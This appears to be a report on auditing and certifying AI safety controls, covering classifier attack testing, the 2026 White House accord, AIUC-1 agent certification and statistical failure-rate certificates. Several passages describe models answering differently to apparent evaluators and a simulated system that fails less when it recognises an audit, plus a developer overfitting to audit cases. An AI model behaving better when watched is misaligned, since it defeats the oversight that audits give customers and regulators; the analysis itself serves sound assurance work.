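Anthropic's own published summary of these results describes the kinds of weakness found and the company's response, but omits the number of testers, hours and attempts, and the success rate. The omissions are understandable, because the work was intended to improve the classifiers and full details could help attackers. But an outsider can't use the summary to calculate a bound on the error rate, and the government testers weren't giving an opinion against published criteria, as an auditor would.

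The same is true of the 2026 tests. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), before Fable 5's launch the US government, AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the new models without finding a universal bypass. After the June suspension, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's support is valuable because it has no product to sell, but "extraordinarily strong" isn't a criterion another tester could check.

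The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Capability tests help an auditor judge how much damage a harmful request could do if the classifiers miss it, but they don't measure how often the classifiers miss one.

Other reviewers work only from documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with reports from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. Such reviewers can find a missing figure or an unsupported claim, but they can't show that a published success rate is wrong.

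Testing a model may change how it behaves. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports research by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in which models behaved differently depending on who appeared to be using them. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious. Because the model's own refusals are part of the defence, reviewers should run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

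### Combining the classifier with other defences

Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, analyses conversations afterwards for signs of misuse and restricts who can use some versions. For example, organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

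A safety case is a way to judge such defences together. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company wants to show that a novice is unlikely to get enough help from its model to make a weapon. It could divide the argument as follows.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A universal bypass takes skilled attackers hundreds of hours to find | Attack tests with known testers and tools | Someone publishes a bypass |
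| The company bans most attackers before they find one | Flags per tester; records of bans | Attackers open new accounts or practise on another model |
| Monitoring detects a working bypass within days | Bypasses that testers use secretly | The monitoring software has the same blind spots as the classifier |
| The company fixes it within days of detection | Past repair times and drills | The flaw requires a redesign |

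The attack tests can support more than the first claim. In the test of the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, someone would make about 3,400 attempts in 30 hours. If the classifier refused only 5% of them, it would produce about 170 flags. A company that banned accounts after 20 flags would stop this attacker long before the 30 hours were up, unless the attacker kept opening new accounts. An auditor could check the ban records and try to open a new account after a ban.

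Detection and repair times matter as much as the effort to find a bypass. Suppose attackers find a new universal bypass every 60 days, and the company takes five days to notice it and three to fix it. Attackers then have a working bypass for about 49 days a year. Cutting the total response time from eight days to four would halve that, the same reduction as if attackers found a new bypass only every 120 days.

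A company can calculate its average detection time only from bypasses it has detected. If an attacker uses a bypass undetected for a year, the average excludes it and looks better than it should. Secret tests avoid this problem because the company's testers know when each test began, so they can measure whether the monitoring team notices and how long it takes.

The most common mistake in such an argument is to multiply failure rates as if the defences were independent. If the classifier and the monitoring software each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the monitoring software misses 80% of the attacks that fooled the classifier, 8% get past both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two ordinary classifiers were more closely related than those of an ordinary classifier and one that reads the model's internal activity. This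 is a good reason to combine different kinds of defence, though the scores came from past attacks, and a new attack could fool both kinds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the risk that AI models act against their developers' wishes. The section supports its argument with eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations, so reviewers can assess each claim separately. But many of the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. An auditor could more easily give an opinion on a narrow claim, such as how long it takes to ban attackers, than on the whole argument.

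### The White House accord

In September 2026, six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

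The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before the minimum standards exist, since the companies can hire them a month before those standards are due. Each company sets its own standards, so one could require its classifier to withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack, while another could require only that its classifier be switched on. Both could then truthfully report that an outside auditor had found them compliant.

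Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor at another firm makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

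The firms' argument is sound, although both could profit from stricter rules, which might exclude cheaper competitors. An evaluator who helped to design a classifier shouldn't give the opinion on it, and customers should know if the evaluator has other contracts with the developer. Desai also points out that technical evaluators understand attacks while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither skill is enough for every part of an AI audit. A firm that is good at SOC 2 reports may need to hire people who can break a classifier.

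Auditors' need for access can conflict with their independence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that such auditors would befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. But he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents. A company could reduce this conflict by having one team work closely with its engineers and a separate team, which doesn't depend on them, write the opinion.

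Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from published findings, but it could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a classifier's weaknesses could show attackers how to exploit them. But critics worry that companies would remove too much. One compromise would be to withhold the attack methods but publish the number of testers, their hours and access, the bypasses they found and the time each took to fix.

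An audit can also be independent and competent but cover too little. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of a misuse classifier could have the same problem if it covered the chatbot but not another route to the same model, such as the interface for software developers.

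## AIUC-1: certifying AI agents with repeated testing

The companies that signed the White House accord will each write their own safety standards. Vendors of AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as sending emails or issuing refunds) can instead apply for certification under AIUC-1, a shared standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. To stay certified, a vendor needs new technical tests at least every three months.

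### The requirements on hostile input

The July 2026 version of the standard accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which responds to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard has 51 requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Under each requirement, AIUC lists what a vendor "should" do and often adds what it "may" do. Three of the security requirements deal with hostile input.

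| Requirement | The vendor should | The vendor may |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing of adversarial robustness (B001) | List the kinds of attack it faces, test against them at least quarterly, keep records, and give each fix an owner and a deadline | Combine these tests with its other security testing |
| Detect adversarial input (B002) | Monitor for injections and jailbreaks, raise alerts, log incidents, and review the detection rules quarterly | Flag hostile input before the model processes it |
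| Implement real-time input filtering (B005) | Filter inputs with an automated moderation tool, with thresholds that reflect the risk | Measure the filter's false positives and false negatives |

The filtering requirement covers input classifiers, but vendors need to provide little evidence about them. myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, an April 2026 copy of AIUC's evidence list, marks the requirement as optional, with a check every 12 months. The typical core evidence is a screenshot of the tool's settings, and a report on the filter's error rates is supplementary. AIUC may have changed the optional status since April, but the July text still lists measuring the filter's errors as something a vendor "may" do. A screenshot provides about as much assurance as a SOC 2 control that only requires the classifier to be running.

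The detection requirement has a different weakness. Vendors are supposed to improve their detection rules by analysing past incidents, but they can only analyse the attacks they noticed.

Most of the evidence about misses must therefore come from the adversarial tests, which are meant to "validate system resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts". Testers might try to jailbreak the agent, hide instructions in material it reads, or trick it into misusing a tool. Other requirements call for third-party tests, also at least quarterly, for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, made-up facts and unauthorised actions. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists the tests for unauthorised actions as mandatory for agents that automate tasks, with a test report as the evidence.

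These tests examine the whole agent. Suppose its filter misses 30% of injections, and the model behind it follows 5% of those that get through. Then 1.5% of attacks succeed. Customers care about this figure, but it doesn't show that the filter is poor. If the vendor later switches to a cheaper model that follows 30% of the injections it receives, 9% of attacks will succeed, even though the filter hasn't changed.

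### From scoping to certificate

Certification starts with choosing which agent, tools and data flows to examine. The agent's capabilities determine which requirements apply, so a chatbot that can't take actions doesn't need a test of its tool calls. An AIUC-accredited auditor then reviews the vendor's policies, settings and records, while AIUC runs the technical tests. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits, says that vendors fix problems before certification and that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate.

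Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified maker of customer service agents, says the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says the vendor also receives a full audit report and a badge to show to buyers.

Letting vendors fix problems first is sensible, but it complicates the statistics. Suppose 2% of all possible attacks work on an agent, and AIUC finds 40 successes in 2,000 attempts. The vendor blocks only those 40 exact prompts, then AIUC reruns the same 2,000 and none succeed. The zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the attack success rate, but a new set of 2,000 attacks would again produce about 40 successes. An auditor should therefore ask whether the final result comes from attacks that the vendor hadn't seen.

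If AIUC reuses its attacks in the quarterly retests, vendors can prepare for them, but if it replaces them all, a change in the failure rate may only mean that the new attacks are harder or easier. It could avoid both problems by reusing the same secret set of attacks, adding new ones each quarter, and reporting the two results separately.

Retests also need many attacks to detect a decline in security reliably. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in March and 4% in June. A one-sided significance test at the 5% level would detect the increase about 58% of the time with 500 attacks in each month, and about 98% of the time with 2,000.

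### The missing failure rate

Published figures suggest that AIUC's tests are about that large. *What is AIUC-1*, from the certified voice AI company ElevenLabs, mentions "thousands of adversarial simulations". ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* quotes the automation company UiPath on "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios".

Neither figure shows how often the agent failed. An agent that passed all 2,000 tests would have a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on its failure rate, while one that failed 100 would have a bound of about 5.9%. The companies behind both agents could truthfully advertise 2,000 tests. The total also covers several kinds of risk. If only 200 of the tests were prompt injections, an agent that resisted all of them would still have a bound of 1.5% on its failure rate for that risk.

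Announcements of new certificates mostly show that a company passed. BlackLine calls itself the first agentic financial operations platform to earn a certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. A buyer who wants to know how often attacks succeeded should ask for the audit report.

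The standard's requirements for outside testing set no pass mark or maximum failure rate. They also leave much of the grading to the vendor, which writes its own list of risks and sets severity levels to suit its "organizational context and risk tolerance". If a bank rated an unauthorised $50 refund as a serious failure and a retailer rated it as minor, their counts of serious failures wouldn't be comparable.

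It is also unclear how badly an agent has to do in a retest to lose its certificate. Fin says that a vendor must have the quarterly tests to keep the certificate, so a vendor that refuses one should lose it. For a bad result, the standard requires documented fixes, with owners and deadlines that depend on severity, but it doesn't specify a failure rate that would trigger suspension. A vendor could perhaps stay certified for weeks while it repaired a serious weakness.

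A single pass mark wouldn't suit every agent, for the same reason that one detection rate wouldn't suit every SOC 2 supplier, but AIUC could publish the failure rate for each type of attack and let buyers judge. Its advice to the FSB goes in this direction, recommending that evidence for important AI systems at banks include acceptance criteria, test conditions, limitations and results. In AIUC's example, a tester tries to make an agent issue an unauthorised refund, and the report records the criteria, findings, repair, retest and remaining risk. The bank, not the assessor, then decides whether that risk is acceptable.

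### When a change makes the result obsolete

A test result describes the version of the agent that AIUC tested, and vendors change their agents often. A vendor that changes its agent's model or instructions every two weeks runs 26 versions a year, and quarterly tests would examine four of them.

In its response to the FSB, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess a system after any "material change", meaning a change that could reasonably alter its risks, the effectiveness of a control or an earlier assurance conclusion. Its examples include:

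- a new model, model version or provider, or different safety settings
- changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the vendor gives the model) or to the guardrails
- new tools, connected systems or sources of data
- wider permissions, or higher limits on the transactions an agent can make
- more memory or autonomy
- new kinds of customers or uses
- a serious incident, worse performance or new threats

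Most of these are changes to the system, but the last item also covers drift from new threats, which can make a result obsolete even if the vendor changes nothing.

The statistical reason for retesting is that each sample comes from one configuration. Suppose an email agent resists all 500 injections in each of four quarterly tests. If the agent stayed the same and each test used new attacks from the same population, an auditor could combine the results and bound the failure rate at 0.15% (3/2,000). If the vendor replaced the model before each test, the auditor would have only 500 attacks on each of four agents, and the bound for each would be 0.6% (3/500). If the vendor replaced the model again the day after the fourth test, the auditor would have no sample for the agent customers are using.

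AIUC prefers targeted reassessment to repeating everything, provided the institution can demonstrate which parts of the system the change didn't affect. This works well when, for example, a vendor lets its email agent read web pages too, because testers can concentrate on instructions hidden in those pages. Targeted reassessment is harder to justify when the vendor rewrites the system prompt, because the model reads the whole prompt before every action. A new sentence asking the agent to be more helpful could make it more likely to obey injections, and testers couldn't rule that out by reading the sentence. It is safer to rerun a stored set of attacks on the new version, much as the National Research Council proposed doing with stored scans for airport software.

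The list is advice to financial institutions, so it doesn't show that AIUC reopens a certificate after each such change. The standard requires vendors to decide which changes need formal approval. It names changes to the model, guardrails and users' workflow, and gives a 10% change in performance on evaluations as an example of a material effect. That limit is loose for a security control, because an agent that resists 95% of attacks could fall to 86% without reaching it, while the share of successful attacks nearly tripled from 5% to 14%.

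AIUC also revises the standard every quarter and modified 26 requirements in the first update of 2026, according to ai-era.pages.dev. Two vendors that earned certificates a few months apart may have met noticeably different requirements, so a buyer should check the version of the standard as well as the version of the agent.

### Pairing AIUC-1 with SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched an offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

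The SOC 2 half contains an accountant's opinion on the vendor's general controls, such as who can access its systems and who approves software changes. The AIUC-1 half adds evidence, including the attack tests, about risks specific to agents.

The two kinds of evidence could support each other. Suppose AIUC tests an agent in March and again in June, and the accountant tests the vendor's record of changes for the whole year. If the record is reliable and shows no changes before June, a customer has good reason to apply the March result to April and May. If it shows a new model on 10 April, the customer knows that AIUC tested a different agent in March. This requires the accountant's examination to cover changes to models, prompts and guardrails.

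A customer could also read too much into the combination. The accountant's opinion covers a failure rate only if one of the vendor's SOC 2 controls specifies one. Otherwise, the customer is relying on AIUC's tests for the failure rate.

### Who checks AIUC?

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser sets out the main objections to the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One is that vendors control the scope. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what they call an agent and which of their agents AIUC examines. They also choose which tools and data flows the audit covers. A company with ten agents could certify only the safest and put the badge on its home page. AIUC did propose a definition of an agent to the FSB, but a definition alone wouldn't stop a vendor from choosing its safest agent.

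Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. AIUC itself told the FSB that a provider's certification doesn't show that a bank has configured and controlled the system properly for its own use.

Vendors also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports.

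Zeltser considers AIUC's own incentives the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when rating agencies were paid by the companies they rated.

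It is normal for one body to write the requirements, accredit those who check them and issue the certificates. Like AIUC, the FIDO Alliance does all three, but separate laboratories test the fingerprint readers. AIUC does the testing itself. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also assesses a vendor's gaps before certification and helps to close them, so it may test defences it recommended.

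AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents directly. This is a better answer than most auditors could give, since an auditor who approves a bad control may lose a client or some reputation, while an insurer has to pay claims. An insurer also needs to know the real failure rate to set its prices.

This discipline is limited because AIUC loses money only if the vendor bought insurance, the policy covers the harm and somebody makes a claim. Suppose a vendor pays AIUC $200,000 a year for certification and insurance, and its agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $20 million loss to customers. If the policy pays at most $1 million, AIUC's expected claims are $50,000 a year, so it makes money by certifying the agent even though customers' expected losses, before any payout, are $1 million a year.

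AIUC could also respond to an agent's high failure rate by raising the insurance premium and still issue the certificate. Insuring agents gives AIUC a reason to measure that rate accurately, but no particular reason to disclose it to the vendor's customers, who would see the same certificate that a much safer agent gets.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest to the FSB and warns that relying on only a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC itself. It has accredited several auditors, including Schellman, the first, and Sensiba, which announced its full accreditation in November (Sensiba (2026)). But if AIUC runs all the technical tests and its attack collection lacks a technique, every certified agent could have the same undetected weakness, whichever firm audited it. Letting other qualified testers run some retests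 would reduce this risk and help outsiders check AIUC's results.

### Certifying the management system instead

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has more conventional oversight. Outside accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies under it. In the United States, ANAB granted the first such accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba.

According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation should set up, run and keep improving an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and processes through which a company handles its AI. A certificate lasts three years, with an audit every year. Sprinto's *ISO 42001 recertification* says that at renewal auditors follow about 10 to 20 AI systems from end to end, checking areas such as monitoring and human oversight. The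 company must fix minor failures to comply within 90 days, and major ones delay the renewal.

These consequences are clearer than those AIUC-1 specifies for a failed retest, but they concern how a company is managed. A company could assess the risk of prompt injection, assign someone to deal with it and review progress every month, and still sell an agent that obeys one injection in five. AIUC's attack tests could reveal that weakness, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could show whether anyone at the company is responsible for fixing it, which is why Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both certificates.

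## Proposed certificates that state a bound on the failure rate

An AIUC-1 certificate doesn't limit how often an agent may fail. In 2026, several researchers proposed certificates that would, and others tried to prove mathematically that a classifier catches everything in a given class of harmful text. Most of their evidence comes from simulations or small experiments, and the results depend heavily on assumptions about who chooses the inputs.

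### A failure limit borrowed from aviation

Aviation regulators limit how often critical equipment may fail. For a function such as flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar approach to certifying AI systems, in two stages.

First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. For a car's automatic braking system, the range might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Levy and Perl want the authority to decide this in public, because engineering calculations can't determine how many missed pedestrians a society should accept.

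Second, the developer uses statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The system passes if the bound is within the limit. RoMA works as follows:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian.
2. Make many random changes to it within the permitted range.
3. For each altered image, record the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer.
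4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and rescale them if they don't.
5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause an error.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the system's internal workings, so an outside body could repeat the test.

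RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. If an error requires a score six standard deviations above the average, the curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even from 1,000 altered images. But a sample of 1,000 provides almost no evidence about scores that extreme, and if the true standard deviation were 10% larger than the estimate, the real probability would be about 25 times higher.

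Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. If that means one percentage point, it is far too coarse for a limit of one in a billion. For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution, even after rescaling. The estimates in one such experiment were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit a normal distribution. A developer could then certify a model for the inputs that meet this condition instead of the ones that matter to users.

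The margin for sampling error is a bigger obstacle. gRoMA uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which at 99% confidence adds

√(ln 100 / 2n)

to the average from n images. For a million images this is about 0.15%, even if RoMA finds no risk in any of them. Reducing it to one in a billion would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. Levy and Perl use the braking system as an illustration, so they didn't have to collect them.

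Ordinary random testing would need fewer cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the 3/n shortcut to the same limit, which gives three billion tests without a failure. If developers could prove by logic that failures occur only in a particular one-thousandth of situations, they could test only those situations and would need about three million tests. This calculation assumes that they know exactly how often each kind of input occurs.

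gRoMA also ignores ordinary mistakes, because it starts from images that the system already classifies correctly. A braking system that missed 10% of pedestrians in clear images, but never changed its answer on the other 90%, would get a perfect score.

RoMA's most serious limitation for security controls is that it treats failures as random accidents, and Levy and Perl explicitly exclude malicious attacks. A prompt classifier could therefore have a certified failure rate for typing errors but no certified rate for jailbreaks. The first stage of the proposal would still be useful for security. The TSA and the FIDO Alliance already do something similar when they set error limits before testing a product.

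### Who is liable when a certified system fails?

Levy and Perl say that setting a failure limit has direct implications for civil liability, but they leave the details to other work. They want to move responsibility towards developers and away from users and human overseers, who usually can't assess the system.

Levy and Perl also suggest that courts might treat the certified rate as a benchmark, as they can with accepted risks in aviation and medicine. This could protect developers as well as hold them to account. Suppose a certified braking system fails to detect a pedestrian, who is injured, but its overall failure rate is within the limit. The developer could argue that it met the authority's standard, while the pedestrian could argue that an acceptable average doesn't excuse this failure. Levy and Perl don't settle who should pay.

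*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that regulation require a company to file a certificate with an expiry date and a commitment to withdraw the system if monitoring raises an alarm. Under that rule, a company that kept the system running after the expiry date or an alarm would have broken a legal duty. An injured person might then not have to prove separately that the company had acted unreasonably, under the American doctrine of negligence per se.

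### Error budgets

The certificate deVadoss proposes covers one exact version of a system, for a declared mix of uses, until a set date. It also names a fallback, such as human staff, to take over if the company withdraws the system. In most examples, the failure limit is 5%, the auditor runs 400 tests, and the system passes if it fails at most 11. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 5% would pass about 1.9% of the time.

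The error budget is the total risk a regulator will accept of wrongly issuing a certificate. A regulator could give a company a budget of 5% and let it divide this among its products. The company might assign 3% to its most valuable product and 0.5% to each of four others. With 400 tests per product, the first could have up to 11 failures and still be certified, and the others up to nine. The chance of any wrong certificate stays at or below 5% however the company divides the budget. The budget has to be set per company, not per product, because otherwise a company could split one product into ten and claim 5% for each.

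An error budget limits the risk of error from unlucky sampling, but the company can still lower the calculated failure rate by declaring a favorable mix of uses. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of ordinary attacks and 40% of translated ones. If 10% of real attacks are translated, it misses 5.8% overall. The company can reduce the calculated rate to about 2.8%, without changing the classifier, by declaring that only 2% of attacks are translated.

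In a simulation of 500 deployments, deVadoss found that companies free to declare any mix of traffic would declare the real one in only 2.4% of them. Among deployments that should have failed, the chance of certification rose from 0.2% to 46%. A large enough penalty for differences between the declared mix and real traffic brought that chance back to about 0.2%. If a regulator learns the real mix later, it can also reweight the original results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes for tests of AI systems. Both remedies are hard to apply to attacks, because the company's records don't show which attacks its classifier missed.

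Even an accurate average can hide a high failure rate in a small group of cases. In another of deVadoss's examples, a system fails on 15% of cases in a group that makes up 1% of its work, and on 2% of the rest. It passes the 400-test audit 85% of the time. Using a random sample to certify the small group separately would take about 31,200 tests, since only one test in a hundred would concern that group. Testers who can make their own attacks could instead write the 312 they need for that group, just as biometric laboratories make fakes of each type.

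Withdrawing a failing system also has drawbacks. In a simulated stream of 2,000 tasks, the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through. Switching to the fallback after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But when each task handled by the fallback was counted as a fifth of a failure, the total was slightly higher than if the company had left the faulty system on. This trade-off matters for a spam filter, but much less for a classifier whose misses could help someone make a weapon, because the drawbacks of almost any fallback are small compared with such a miss.

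### Systems that recognise an audit

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in an audit as in use. deVadoss studied a system that instead fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. The table gives the probability that this system wrongly receives a certificate with a 5% limit on the failure rate after 400 tests.

| True failure rate | Recognises no tests | Recognises half | Recognises all |
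|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.743 |
| 8% | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

The system in the first row fails on 6% of real tasks. If it recognises every test, it fails on only 2.4% of the audit, or about ten of 400 tests, so it usually passes.

A bigger audit would make this worse, because extra tests only measure more precisely how a system behaves when it is being audited. With 4,000 tests, a system could fail roughly 170 and still pass. One that recognised every test would fail about 96, so it would almost certainly get the certificate.

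The 60% figure is an assumption, and deVadoss tested no real systems. Still, a system recognising its auditor is a realistic worry, because Transluce found that models answer differently depending on who appears to be using them. A simple classifier can't detect an audit, but its owner may recognise the auditor's account and apply a stricter threshold to it.

deVadoss's remedy is a sealed audit:

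1. Before the audit period, the auditor randomly chooses which real cases to examine.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the list yet, and the auditor can't change it.
3. The system handles all its cases as usual.
4. Independent reviewers judge the chosen cases, and the auditor opens the envelope.

In a sealed audit, nobody outside the audit knows which cases are audited, so the system can't behave better on them. The 6% system gets a certificate with probability 0.002, however well it recognises ordinary tests.

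This works well when failures are common in real traffic, but attacks are usually so rare that a sealed sample would contain few or none. Auditors could hide their own attacks in live traffic instead. Keeping the audit secret would then depend on how well they imitate real attackers, which cryptography can't guarantee.

### Retrying until a pass

A test with a small risk of error can become unreliable if a company may take it repeatedly. Suppose an auditor certifies any system that fails at most 12 of 400 tests. The auditor would wrongly certify a system with a 5% failure rate about 3.6% of the time. If the company can try 24 times with fresh tests, the chance that the system passes at least once is 1 − 0.964²⁴, or about 58%, even if the system never improves.

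In deVadoss's simulation, a company withdraws a system and applies again 24 times. Each new version has a 70% chance of being good, meaning its failure rate is 2%. Otherwise its failure rate is exactly 5%, which is just too high. deVadoss compared three rules for how much risk of error to allow at each attempt.

| Rule | Chance of at least one wrong certificate | Share of good versions certified |
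|---|---|---|
| Same risk every time | 23% | 94% |
| Half as much risk each time | 1% | 21% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving the risk at each attempt keeps the total within the budget, but passing soon becomes nearly impossible. By the fifteenth attempt, a version can fail at most two of 400 tests to pass, and a good version does so only about 1% of the time. The auditor could compensate by running more tests. At the tenth attempt, about 1,100 tests would give a good version a 90% chance of passing.

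Under alpha-investing, the company starts with a budget, loses some of it with each failed attempt and earns some back with each pass. This roughly limits the share of certificates that are wrong, which was 2.7% in the simulation, but not the chance of ever issuing a wrong one. A regulator overseeing thousands of low-risk products might reasonably prefer this method. For a classifier that guards against weapons requests, where one wrong certificate could do great harm, halving the risk and paying for larger tests seems safer.

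Retrying matters most for systems close to the limit. When deVadoss gave the bad versions an 8% failure rate, fewer than one series in 1,000 produced a wrong certificate under any of the rules. But no rule helps if the certifier doesn't know about earlier attempts. A company could fail with one auditor, hire another and report only the pass.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

Developers have good reasons not to hand a classifier to an auditor, since attackers could use a leaked copy to search for bypasses in private. Cryptography offers a way to prove a test result without disclosing the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how to do this securely:

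1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the model without revealing it.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model achieved the required result but reveals nothing else about it.

The developer can later attach a similar proof to each answer it gives a customer, to show that it hasn't switched to another model.

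Suppose the auditor wants to certify an error rate of t and allows a margin of m. The model passes if its observed error rate is at most t + m, and the certificate guarantees that the true rate is at most t + 2m. The chance of wrongly passing a model above that guaranteed rate is at most

2e^(−2nm²),

and so is the chance of wrongly failing one that meets the target. With 10,000 tests and a margin of two percentage points, or 40,000 tests and a margin of one point, both chances are below 0.1%. If the target is 5%, the larger test would guarantee a true error rate of at most 7%, and the smaller one at most 9%.

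The guarantee fails if the developer sees the test cases before committing to a model. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer puts the audit cases into its training data with the right answers, surrounds each one with nearly identical cases labelled "deny", and trains the model honestly on the result. The model then gives the right answers in the audit and denies almost everything else. In one of their attacks, a model scored over 99% on the audit and under 30% on fresh cases from the same source.

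The zero-knowledge proof in this attack is valid, since the model did achieve that score. A proof that the developer followed the correct training procedure doesn't help either, because the attack manipulates the training data. Statistical checks that compare the training data with the audit data can also fail, because the developer can add extra copies of the audit cases until the two look alike. The attack worked even when the developer knew only a small part of the audit data.

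Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable if the auditor used a public dataset, as their designers had often suggested. Luck and colleagues proved that the attack works on decision trees, a simple kind of model. Their results for neural networks are only preliminary, but overfitting to a known test is a familiar problem for every kind of classifier.

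An auditor of a misuse classifier would need new, unpublished attacks for every audit, because the developer normally sees the attacks during the test. This makes 40,000 tests very expensive. Further cryptography could hide the attacks from the developer, but it would add to the cost. The proof would still show only how the model performed on the auditor's sample.

### Formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers

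In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to avoid sampling attacks by asking whether a classifier is guaranteed to flag every point in a region of harmful content.

Defining such a region in plain text is hard, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Kezins and colleagues instead use the classifier's internal representation, a long list of numbers that the model produces from a piece of text. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. They collected the representations of 10,000 toxic statements and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. If wᵢ is the weight for that number, the lowest possible total in the box is

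Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

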